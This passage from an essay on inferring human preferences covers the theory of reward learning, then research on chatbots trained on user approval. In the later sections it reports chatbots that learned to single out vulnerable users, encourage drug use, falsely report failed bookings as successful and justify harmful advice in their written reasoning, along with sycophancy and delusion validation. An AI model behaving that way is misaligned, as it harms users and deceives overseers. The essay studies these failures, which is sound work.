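Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the man's whole policy, so further experiments would reveal nothing new about his behaviour. They then prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. The man's behaviour is therefore consistent with his only wish being to dance in a ballet and his being hopeless at pursuing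 it.

This ambiguity is worse than the one in Bradley–Terry scores because it can reverse the ranking of the options. Adding ten to every Bradley–Terry score leaves the ranking the same.

The machine can't protect the man by hedging either. Suppose it has to decide whether to let each bet through, without knowing whether betting is worth 1 to him and abstaining 0, or the other way round. If it lets every bet through, he loses either nothing or 1 a night compared with the better choice. If it tosses a coin, he loses 0.5 on average in both cases, which is the smallest loss it can guarantee. More generally, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible, a result Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

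### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The theory that the man always chooses what he hates seems needlessly complicated, so one might expect this rule to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this expectation by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

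Any pair of planner and reward that explains the gambler must generate all his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Suppose that program has 1,000 lines. A trivial explanation can come very close to this minimum. We could say that the man wants nothing and that the 1,000 lines are simply what he does. Or we could give him a point for doing whatever the 1,000 lines prescribe and say that he likes points. Either explanation might add five lines. This works even if the shortest program simulates his real desires and reasoning, because we can put the whole simulation into the planner and set every reward to zero.

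The perverse explanation is hardly more complicated than its opposite. If a planner and a set of rewards together fit the behaviour, negating both gives another pair that fits it equally well. We therefore can't tell a man who loves betting from one who hates it by preferring the simpler explanation.

These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is one character long, but only if they already knew that explanation. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't solve it either, because a false explanation can be split between them in a way that meets this requirement.

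Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the explanation a sensible person would give is longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify how much the gambler overrates his chances, and on which bets. Real biases are oddly specific. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, and may change their answers when the questions come in a different order. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, but the argument barely needs it, because simplicity would still not select that explanation if it were only as short as the degenerate ones.

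### Assumptions and prejudices

Designers therefore need assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". The result supports one premise of the philosophical objection to sorting preferences, that facts alone don't provide a standard, but it doesn't show that every standard is prejudiced.

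One such assumption is that people don't always choose what they hate. Almost no one could understand even their own family without it. Another, which is a prejudice, is that poor people who gamble can't do arithmetic. Neither follows from the gambler's behaviour, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other. But anyone who grants that people usually try to answer test questions correctly can check the second assumption by giving some poor gamblers an arithmetic test. A modest assumption can thus make a lot of evidence usable, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions plus enough data will be sufficient.

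They point out that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They infer that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation. A designer could start from those assumptions, but shared assumptions can be wrong, as they were when doctors agreed that homosexuality was an illness.

It may also help to look at how somebody reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and think she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think he has the better hand because he is playing so confidently. Her aims in the two cases are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this check relies on the program's labels meaning what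 they appear to mean, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

Even the correct reward function would describe only what a person wants, and somebody would still have to decide which of those wants are proper interests.

### Building errors into the model

Before Armstrong and Mindermann published their theorem, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had tried adding assumptions in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They built particular mistakes that people make into their model of the person. Their program calculates how probable different combinations of tastes, beliefs and degrees of impatience are, given what the observed person did.

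One model of impatience divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay. If the delay is in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so a person takes the $100. If the same choice is 30 days away, the $100 is worth about 3.23 and the $110, a day later, about 3.44, so he would rather wait for the $110. When the day arrives, he changes his mind and takes the $100.

In their main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop. A model that allows for temptation can explain both walks by assuming that both women prefer the cafe, but Alice gives in when she is near the doughnuts and Beth stays away from them to avoid doing the same. A false belief could also explain Beth's route. If a noodle shop along the way is closed, she may have been going there for lunch without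 knowing it was closed.

Evans and colleagues then considered a person who had gone to a doughnut shop twice and the cafe once, taking Beth's detour on the cafe trip. Counting visits would suggest that the person preferred doughnuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, and a higher one if they assumed that people choose less randomly. They showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. That margin includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that most people allow for temptation when judging what someone prefers, but better evidence that they don't just count visits.

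The model relies on at least two normative assumptions. First, it allows for random error, as the Boltzmann model does, but not for people who systematically choose the worst option, so it excludes the perverse gambler. Second, it treats a person's preference before discounting as the real one and impatience as a departure from it. Both assumptions are plausible for choices about lunch. Evans and colleagues tested the results against human judgement, which depends on similar assumptions, and said that finding another standard should be a priority.

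A model of this kind can correct only the errors on its list. It could infer that the gambler overestimates his chances or is impatient. But if an app cultivated his taste for betting, the model would infer that he likes betting, just as it would infer that the woman with anorexia likes being thin. A designer could add cultivated tastes and pathological values to the list, but she would first have to decide whether they are errors.

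*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the person starts out choosing badly and improves. In one version, his average shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, his choices gradually settle into the Boltzmann pattern around the best ones. For each version, the paper proves that some methods of inferring his preferences come with guarantees, or that no such guarantee is possible. Improvement is a reasonable assumption for somebody learning to drive, but the gambler's habit also grew with practice, and a system that gave more weight to his later choices would favour the ones the app had influenced most.

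### Discarding suspect choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) treat choices as a guide to welfare because they are choices, whatever produced them, instead of looking for hidden aims. The analyst records the options and the "ancillary condition" under which the person chose, meaning a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but has no bearing on how good the options are, such as the time of the decision or which option was the default. The analyst can then discard choices made under suspect conditions, such as when somebody confused or manipulated the chooser. Among the remaining choices, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

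This rule never ranks x above y, y above z and z above x. It also ranks as many options as any rule can without overruling a choice the analyst has kept. It leaves options unranked when choices between them conflict. One of Bernheim and Rangel's examples is a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. The rule ranks neither strawberry jam nor taking nothing above the other, because the shopper has chosen each over the other.

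Suppose the gambler makes twelve decisions about whether to bet. On nine evenings the app sends him a free bet and he uses it. On three Sunday mornings it sends nothing and he keeps his money. If the analyst counts all twelve decisions, neither option ranks above the other, so any ranking depends on which decisions she discards. If she discards the evenings because the app was manipulating him, keeping his money ranks above betting. Another analyst might discard the mornings because the gambler can't properly imagine the excitement of a match at that hour, and then betting ranks higher.

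Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who chooses one option in advance and the other when the moment comes. One analyst may trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, while another may trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is near. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", they write. They want analysts to state openly which choices they discard and to justify this by objective criteria where possible, which is better than hiding the judgement in a formula.

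The method fails for a man who bets under every condition, because discarding some of his choices still leaves none in which he keeps his money. It also fails for the woman with anorexia if she refuses food at every meal. It can also miss what attracts a person. Fanciullo discusses a woman called Jill, who would love wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. If she always keeps her promise, the method ranks water above wine. A waiter could rely on that ranking, but it would mislead anyone trying to find out what she enjoys.

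### The rational agent inside

Some economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without making mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, which an outer layer of psychology prevents it from satisfying. Psychologists have studied the outer layer in detail, but these economists assume the inner agent is rational without describing any psychology that could make it so.

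One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students could choose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others received the mug first and could then sell it back, and their median valuation was $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things. Psychologists can explain the gap by saying that people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. This explanation doesn't require the mug to have a true price, and it gives no reason to think that $3.12 is closer to one than $7.12.

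In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Whatever the delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy. The time of the decision is a poor reason for wanting a Mars bar rather than an apple next week, but the inconsistency between a person's choices doesn't show which one is the mistake.

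Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When two suppliers sell identical electricity at different prices, it is safe to assume that people would rather pay less. If two bookmakers offer different odds on the same match, a gambler who takes the worse odds has probably made a mistake. But there is no similarly objective way to rank betting against not betting.

Their objection applies directly to the method of Evans and colleagues, which models a person's choices as fixed tastes plus errors. It mostly doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel, whose method doesn't need the mug to have a single underlying value for each person. If one student showed both valuations, their rule would rank $8 above the mug and the mug above $3, but it would not rank the mug against $5.

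In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends the idea behind purification without assuming an inner agent. He relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. A person can aim at coherence without already having a coherent self inside her. However, there is usually more than one way to become coherent. For example, a man who wants both to keep his savings and to bet them could give up either wish.

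Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, explain behaviour without a reward function. On their theory, people act by completing patterns, as a language model does, in effect answering the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" This somewhat resembles the supposedly absurd explanation that the gambler wants nothing and simply does what he does. Leibo and colleagues even appeal to Occam's razor to support their theory. But they don't deny that incentives affect people, and they want to explain how tastes arise from experience and culture.

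If they are right, there is no reward function behind the gambler's bets for a designer to find. She also can't use rationality as a neutral benchmark for spotting his mistakes, because they hold that standards of rationality vary between communities. But the gambler would still need enough money to live on, however his brain produces his decisions.

### Changes of mind and noise

The gambler's behaviour has been perfectly regular so far, but real people often give different answers to the same question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when people decide which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they drank before their diagnosis.

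Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed every attention check. The analysis covers the 404 of these who completed at least three of the five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when several considerations favoured each patient.

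The study also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked whether the models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. Splitting participants at the median for stability of answers and stability of models gave 147 people who were stable on both measures, 153 on neither and 104 on only one. One kind of model, trained on each person's own answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everybody's answers. In the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse over time.

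A system should presumably follow a changed answer if the person has reconsidered how much a patient's drinking should count, but ignore it if she was just tired. Suppose two participants each see the same comparison ten times. One picks patient A eight times and then patient B twice. The other picks B the third and seventh times and A the rest. Both depart from their usual answer 20 percent of the time. The first participant seems more likely to have changed her mind, but fatigue in the last session could have produced the same sequence.

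In a study by Keswani and colleagues, the participants whose answers were most stable came to rely on fewer of the patients' features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should learn from their later answers, or they may have been saving effort, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't settle such questions for an individual, even when collected over time, because they don't show why the person changed.

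The participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions over at most two weeks, so the percentages may not apply to doctors or to people deciding about their own lives. The missing reasons are a more general problem, and Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices. What a person says is also behaviour, so a designer who relies on it has to assume that people usually mean what they say and have some idea why they chose as they did. Under that assumption, the gambler's statement that he hates every bet would count for at least something.

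## What happens when systems learn from unsorted preferences

Developers can train a system on people's reactions without knowing the reasons for them. The system then gives people more of what they seemed to want, and this may change what they want next. A weak or rare preference can become strong after a few rounds.

### Three rounds of training

Suppose a man half suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him. He describes their behaviour to a chatbot, which either agrees with him or suggests a more ordinary explanation, and he rates the answer thumbs up or thumbs down. The developer collects many such ratings and trains the chatbot to give more answers like the ones people liked.

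Suppose users like him approve of 60 percent of the agreeing answers and 40 percent of the duller ones, and the chatbot starts by giving each kind half the time. If the developer trains it to imitate only the answers that got a thumbs up, 60 percent of those answers will be agreeing ones. If the chatbot then agrees 60 percent of the time and the developer repeats the process twice, the share rises to 69 percent and then to 77 percent. The training turns the users' mild preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot, even though the preference itself hasn't changed.

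The users may change as well. If hearing agreement makes them like it more, they might approve of 70 percent of agreeing answers and 30 percent of duller ones in the second round, and of 80 and 20 percent in the third. The chatbot would then end up agreeing 93 percent of the time. Its overall approval rate would rise from 50 to 76 percent, compared with 55 percent if the users had not changed. A developer who judged the chatbot by approval would think it performed better the more it changed its users.

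Researchers have mostly tested the parts of this loop separately. Following people while a system is retrained several times would be expensive, and deliberately exposing vulnerable people to the loop would be hard to justify.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, avoided this problem by using a language model to simulate users and predict how they would rate each reply. Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to avoid harmful answers. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst, then repeated the process with the updated model.

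The study had four settings. In one, users talked about problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them to give in. In the others, users tried to book tickets with a faulty tool, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and agreeing with extreme political views. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

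At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which isn't realistic. The researchers therefore repeated the drug-use setting with a mixed population, in which as few as 2 percent of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them. In the main version, this information hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint.

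Training produces this because it rewards a chatbot for adapting to each user. Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve only of cautious advice and two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone cautious advice gets 98 approvals, while one that tells the two groups apart and gives each the advice it likes gets 100. Sensible users would outvote the others if the chatbot had to treat everyone alike. A designer can't rely on that when the chatbot adapts to each person, because it can satisfy the 98 and still harm the two.

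Such harm is also hard to notice. When 2 percent of users were open to manipulation, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot produced its answers, but anyone checking it for bad intent would have found mostly concern for the user. The researchers tried to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, with mixed results. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

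The experiment involved no real people, so it can't show that anyone was harmed or how many people would reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues concede that one setting was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it and then gave better ratings. The experiment does show that if a few users reward answers that are bad for them, ordinary training can produce a model that detects those users and exploits them.

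### Whether larger models do better

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest, then calculated the rank correlation between this difference and model size. The correlation is 1 if the difference always increases with size and −1 if it always decreases.

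Larger models were generally safer when the chatbot played a therapist (correlation −0.84), but worse when it gave general advice (0.81) or answered political questions (0.72). The therapy prompts stated the chatbot's role and described the user as vulnerable. In the other settings, the chatbot had to infer what the user wanted from the way they wrote. When Eshuijs and colleagues made the general advice setting more like therapy and removed the differences in writing style, the correlation moved towards the therapy result. Larger models seem better both at following an explicit warning and at detecting that a user wants validation.

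The protection in the therapy setting apparently came from earlier safety training, not just from model size. Two models with about seven billion parameters and no such training exploited users about as much as the smallest chatbots did.

Even users who rewarded exploitation gave good ratings to other behaviour too. In both advice settings, for example, the simulated users also liked it when the chatbot asked them a question. So training on a harmful preference doesn't always produce harmful behaviour. The result depends partly on what else the person likes and on how the system tends to answer before training. The simple loop doesn't capture this, because users in it could reward only agreement. But the models were small by current standards, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest ones.

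### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version praised people's ideas extravagantly. OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After widespread complaints, OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

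In a longer explanation published in May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

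This is a company's account of its own mistake, and the company changed several things at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. The episode was also too short to show how the flattery affected people. But it does show that real approval can mislead a developer, because people can like each answer without wanting a chatbot that always answers that way. Early ratings of the new version were favourable, but many users disliked the flattery once they noticed it across all their conversations.

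### What agreement does to people

Experiments with real participants can test the other half of the loop, in which the system's answers change the user. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two such experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot, which flattered or agreed with them too readily, became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

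Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so although some of these people may have been in the right, the two groups should have been about equally likely to be at fault, and the difference between them came from the chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that agreement can change what people intend to do while earning higher ratings. But it measured intentions soon after a conversation, and people who feel vindicated then may still apologise later.

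Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found similar effects on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but saw the disagreeable one as highly biased. A developer who tried to detect flattery by asking users which chatbot was biased would therefore get the wrong answer.

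Neither set of experiments shows that getting more agreement makes people want more of it, which is what raised the imagined chatbot's agreement from 77 percent to 93 percent. Participants' greater willingness to come back makes this effect plausible, but testing it would require following the same people for months.

### Disempowering conversations

To estimate how often this goes badly wrong in ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of it in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a single week in December 2025. Claude.ai is the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work. The paper calls a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition resembles the philosophical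 tests for false beliefs and inauthentic desires, although the researchers had to use a language model to read and rate the transcripts.

Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality if Claude confirmed a delusional belief, whether or not the user ended up more deluded. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent) had severe potential of this kind. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

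In conversations that risked distorting users' view of reality, Claude tended to validate what the user already believed, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and seldom made things up. Users typically asked for validation, got it, and then made a larger claim based on it. In one group of conversations, people began with a suspicion and ended with elaborate stories of surveillance, treating ordinary technical glitches as evidence. This resembles the loop of the man who suspects his colleagues, but it happened within one conversation, without retraining.

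The researchers also found cases where the potential seemed to have become real. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. In 0.018 percent, users seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a personal message that Claude had drafted. These users often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who appeared to have adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them.

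This is a problem for any plan that relies on users to correct the system afterwards. Someone who regrets a message can complain, and a developer can learn from the complaint, but a person who now believes in a conspiracy may be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it. Similarly, the man who fears poison would thank an assistant for warning him about his pills.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. The researchers also tested a reward function that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave the more disempowering of two replies a higher score. A system trained to maximise that score could therefore learn disempowering habits even without any thumbs-up data.

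The high ratings may have an innocent explanation, because some people want to hand over decisions and can do so without losing anything they value. The ratings also come only from people who chose to leave one. Among rated conversations, disempowering patterns became more common over the year, especially after May 2025, but the researchers can't say whether Claude changed, its users changed, or only the kind of user who leaves ratings changed. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regretted something a week later would not usually go back and tell the chatbot.

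OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The close resemblance to Sharma and colleagues' figure means little, because they counted conversations and OpenAI counted users. OpenAI's estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. Many people have delusions for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some of them will also use one.

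### How chatbots answer a deluded user

Researchers can't ethically give a deluded person a chatbot that may make him worse, so they invent deluded users. For *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues made up a withdrawn, depressed man called Lee, who gradually becomes convinced that the world is a computer simulation. One of the researchers played Lee in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant, an OpenAI model, which joined in with the delusion. The team then gave the transcript to five other models as if it were their own earlier conversation, and sent each one new messages from Lee. In one message, he proposed to stop taking his psychiatric medication.

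Each model saw either no earlier conversation, the first 50 turns, or all 116. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help. The average risk score for the original 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast's score was already 1.65 with no history and didn't change significantly.

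The other two models got safer with more history. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full transcript. Both models treated what Lee had said earlier as evidence that he was unwell. Claude often apologised for its supposed part in building the delusion and urged him to talk to somebody. But in a few replies to the full transcript, it accepted part of the delusion to argue against something dangerous.

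Gemini did this more often. It told Lee to stay on his medication, but argued that this would help him keep recording glitches in the simulation. That argument would give Lee a reason to stop if he came to think the pills made the glitches harder to see, though someone who wanted only to predict whether he would take them might count it as a success. When the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test, Gemini described its failures accurately. It evidently had the relevant knowledge, but the long conversation seems to have kept Gemini from using it.

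Flattery did not reliably indicate how harmful a reply was. The raters scored it separately from acceptance of the delusion, and in some of the most harmful replies the chatbot didn't flatter Lee but took his premise for granted and answered the next question.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used many more simulated people but shorter conversations. The researchers created 30 characters from features of 40 publicly reported cases and had a language model play them in 4,200 conversations with six chatbots, each 16 turns long. Each character had two matched versions that became equally distressed, but only one was deluded, so the researchers could separate the effect of the delusion from that of the distress.

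GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of their replies to deluded users, compared with 41 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53 and 61 percent for three smaller models. In the most dangerous part of the conversation, when the user talked about harming himself or somebody else, OLMo-3-7B, one of the small models, suggested help in 8.3 percent of its replies to deluded users, compared with 37.2 percent of its replies to users who were only distressed.

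When researchers had the failing models assess users' distress before replying, the models detected it nearly as often in deluded users as in the others. The failure seemed to depend on how long a chatbot had accepted the user's premise without challenging it. Longer runs of acceptance were associated with fewer suggestions of help for deluded users, but slightly more for users who were only distressed.

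In both studies, models differed enormously, and the best ones available by 2026 could resist a delusion for at least as long as the tests lasted. So learning from people's preferences doesn't make this failure inevitable. The studies don't explain why some models do better, because companies publish little about their training. Nicholls and colleagues used one character and usually a single reply to each message. Aquilina and colleagues left out delusions of persecution, such as the fear of being poisoned in the earlier example. The more basic limitation is that neither study involved real patients, so neither could measure whether the replies made anyone better or worse. A real patient might only be annoyed by a reply that raters call dangerous, or might react to a "safe" one by closing the app and looking for a chatbot that agrees with him.

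### Transcripts from people who were harmed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied real people instead. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), says the study analysed verbatim transcripts from 19 cases. Typically, a person expressed a grandiose or paranoid idea and the chatbot encouraged it, sometimes helping work out the details. The chatbot also gave affectionate reassurance, and some users came to think they had found a uniquely conscious machine. People lost relationships and careers, and one participant died by suicide.

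The transcripts provide real evidence for part of the loop that simulations can only imitate. Nicholls and colleagues report that when users expressed attachment to the chatbot or said it was sentient, it often responded in kind, and much longer conversations tended to follow. A company that rewarded its system for keeping people talking would also reward these exchanges. The chatbot's replies may not have caused the longer conversations, though, since the most devoted users would probably have stayed longer anyway.

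These cases show that such conversations happen and what they look like, but not how common they are, because the researchers started from people whose conversations had gone badly. Users who told a chatbot that it was conscious and came to no harm wouldn't be in the study, however many there were. It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether someone would have become deluded without the chatbot.

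### Whether detecting false beliefs is the right aim

*Delusion Is Not a Bug*, an article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that building a detector for delusions misunderstands the problem. It describes a delusion as more than a false belief: a conviction that makes life feel meaningful and settled when a person is uncertain. Language models produce coherent text without judging whether it is true, so a chatbot may give someone a neat explanation for a strange experience before he has had time to examine the experience. The article calls this danger "premature coherence", and says that safety should mean protecting people's ability to stay uncertain long enough to think.

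This fits the evidence about how delusions grow. Many of the Claude users who built up persecution stories had asked at some point whether they were crazy. When they asked, they may have had no fixed belief to detect, and perhaps no settled preference to learn. The tests for sorting preferences assume that a person already has a preference, but the chatbot may be helping to form one. Since people give better ratings to confident agreement, training on those ratings would tend to reward the chatbot for settling the question early.

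This is also why a detector might be too strict with harmless beliefs. Many people hold odd convictions that help them to live, and a machine that challenged every one would be insufferable. But leaving someone uncertain doesn't always help him. If a chatbot only persuaded the man who fears poison that there was an even chance his pill was safe, he would still refuse it. Somebody has to tell him fairly plainly that it is safe, and a chatbot could do that while also suggesting that he ask a pharmacist to check it.

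## Rules for selecting the preferences a system should learn

If a chatbot plainly tells a man that his pill is safe, he might well give the answer a thumbs down. Developers who treat his rating like any other will train the chatbot not to say so next time, so they need a rule about which reactions to learn from.

Developers have five main options for selecting the preferences a system should learn. They can give suspect choices less weight, correct a person's beliefs before inferring what she wants, ask which of her preferences she endorses, judge changes in her by what she wanted before the system influenced her, or have the system stay uncertain and ask for help. Developers can combine these options, but each depends on information they often don't have.

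### Giving suspect choices less weight

Developers can flag choices that seem to come from illness, manipulation or malice, and give them less weight. Almost any of the tests can be used this way if someone can turn it into a flag. Suppose that in 100 comparisons between a flattering answer and a frank one, people preferred the flattering answer 70 times. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that best fits these choices is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 in favour of the flattering answer.

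She then finds that in 50 of those 70 cases, the chatbot had been praising the user for hours before he chose. She flags the 50 and gives each a weight of w, so that it counts as a fraction w of an ordinary choice. The gap becomes

ln((20 + 50w) / 30)

The weight w alone determines which answer the chatbot learns to give. If w is 0.2, the flagged choices count as 10, the two answers tie at 30 each, and the gap is 0. If w is 0, the gap is ln(20/30), or about −0.41, and the chatbot learns to give the frank answer.

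She might set w to the proportion of flagged choices that she thinks are sound. If she thinks it is one in five, the answers tie. But to estimate that proportion she needs a way to tell sound choices from unsound ones, which she had hoped to get from the flag. She may also choose a lower weight because she believes needless flattery harms people more than needless bluntness does. That belief is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what is good for people, and she can't infer it from the comparisons.

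She has also checked only the people who chose the other answer. Suppose 20 of the 30 people who chose the frank answer were depressed and thought they deserved harsh treatment. If she flags them too, at the same weight of 0.2, the frank answer has 10 + 4 = 14 against 30, and the gap rises back to 0.76. Examining only the choices she dislikes will tend to confirm her opinion, so she should at least apply the same standard to both answers.

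Some flags will also be wrong. If software that looks for delusions flags the language of a small church, the church's members lose four-fifths of their influence on how the chatbot talks to everyone, probably without finding out.

Flagging distorted preferences, even perfectly, only allows a developer to remove them. Edelman and colleagues make the same criticism of economists' corrections, which can exclude obviously distorted preferences but do little else. If a developer discards every choice the man who fears poison makes about his medicine, the system won't learn that he wants to avoid it, but it also won't learn that he wants to live.

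### Correcting beliefs before inferring preferences

The designer can learn from a choice based on a false belief by applying the informed-preference test and training the system on what the person would have chosen without that belief.

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot whether her manuscript is ready to send to publishers, and she prefers the answer "yes". If she took it for an honest opinion and the book is a mess, she probably wanted an accurate assessment and didn't get one. Her corrected preference would favour the frank answer. But if she had already decided to rewrite the book and only wanted cheering up, the flattering answer was the right one, and her preference needs no correction. She makes the same choice in both cases, and observing more of her choices wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

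The developer could show her an editor's report and ask her to compare the answers again. This is better than guessing, but it is expensive and works only with people who accept the evidence. The man who fears poison, for example, would reject a report because he would assume that the pharmacist had written it.

Somebody also has to decide which beliefs are false. The developer can ask an expert about a pill or a manuscript, but not about every subject a chatbot discusses, so she may be tempted to let the chatbot's own model judge what would really be good for people.

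### When a model judges people's long-term interests

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2026) tests how this might work, using the distinction in political theory between delegates and trustees. A delegate votes as the people she represents would, while a trustee votes for what she thinks is best for them. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he would act as a trustee.

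The study used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then gave them to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good each result would be for that person. In one version, the model scored a yes vote and a no vote from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores, weighting each successive period by another factor of α, so a low α favours the near future and an α of 1 weights all thirty years equally.

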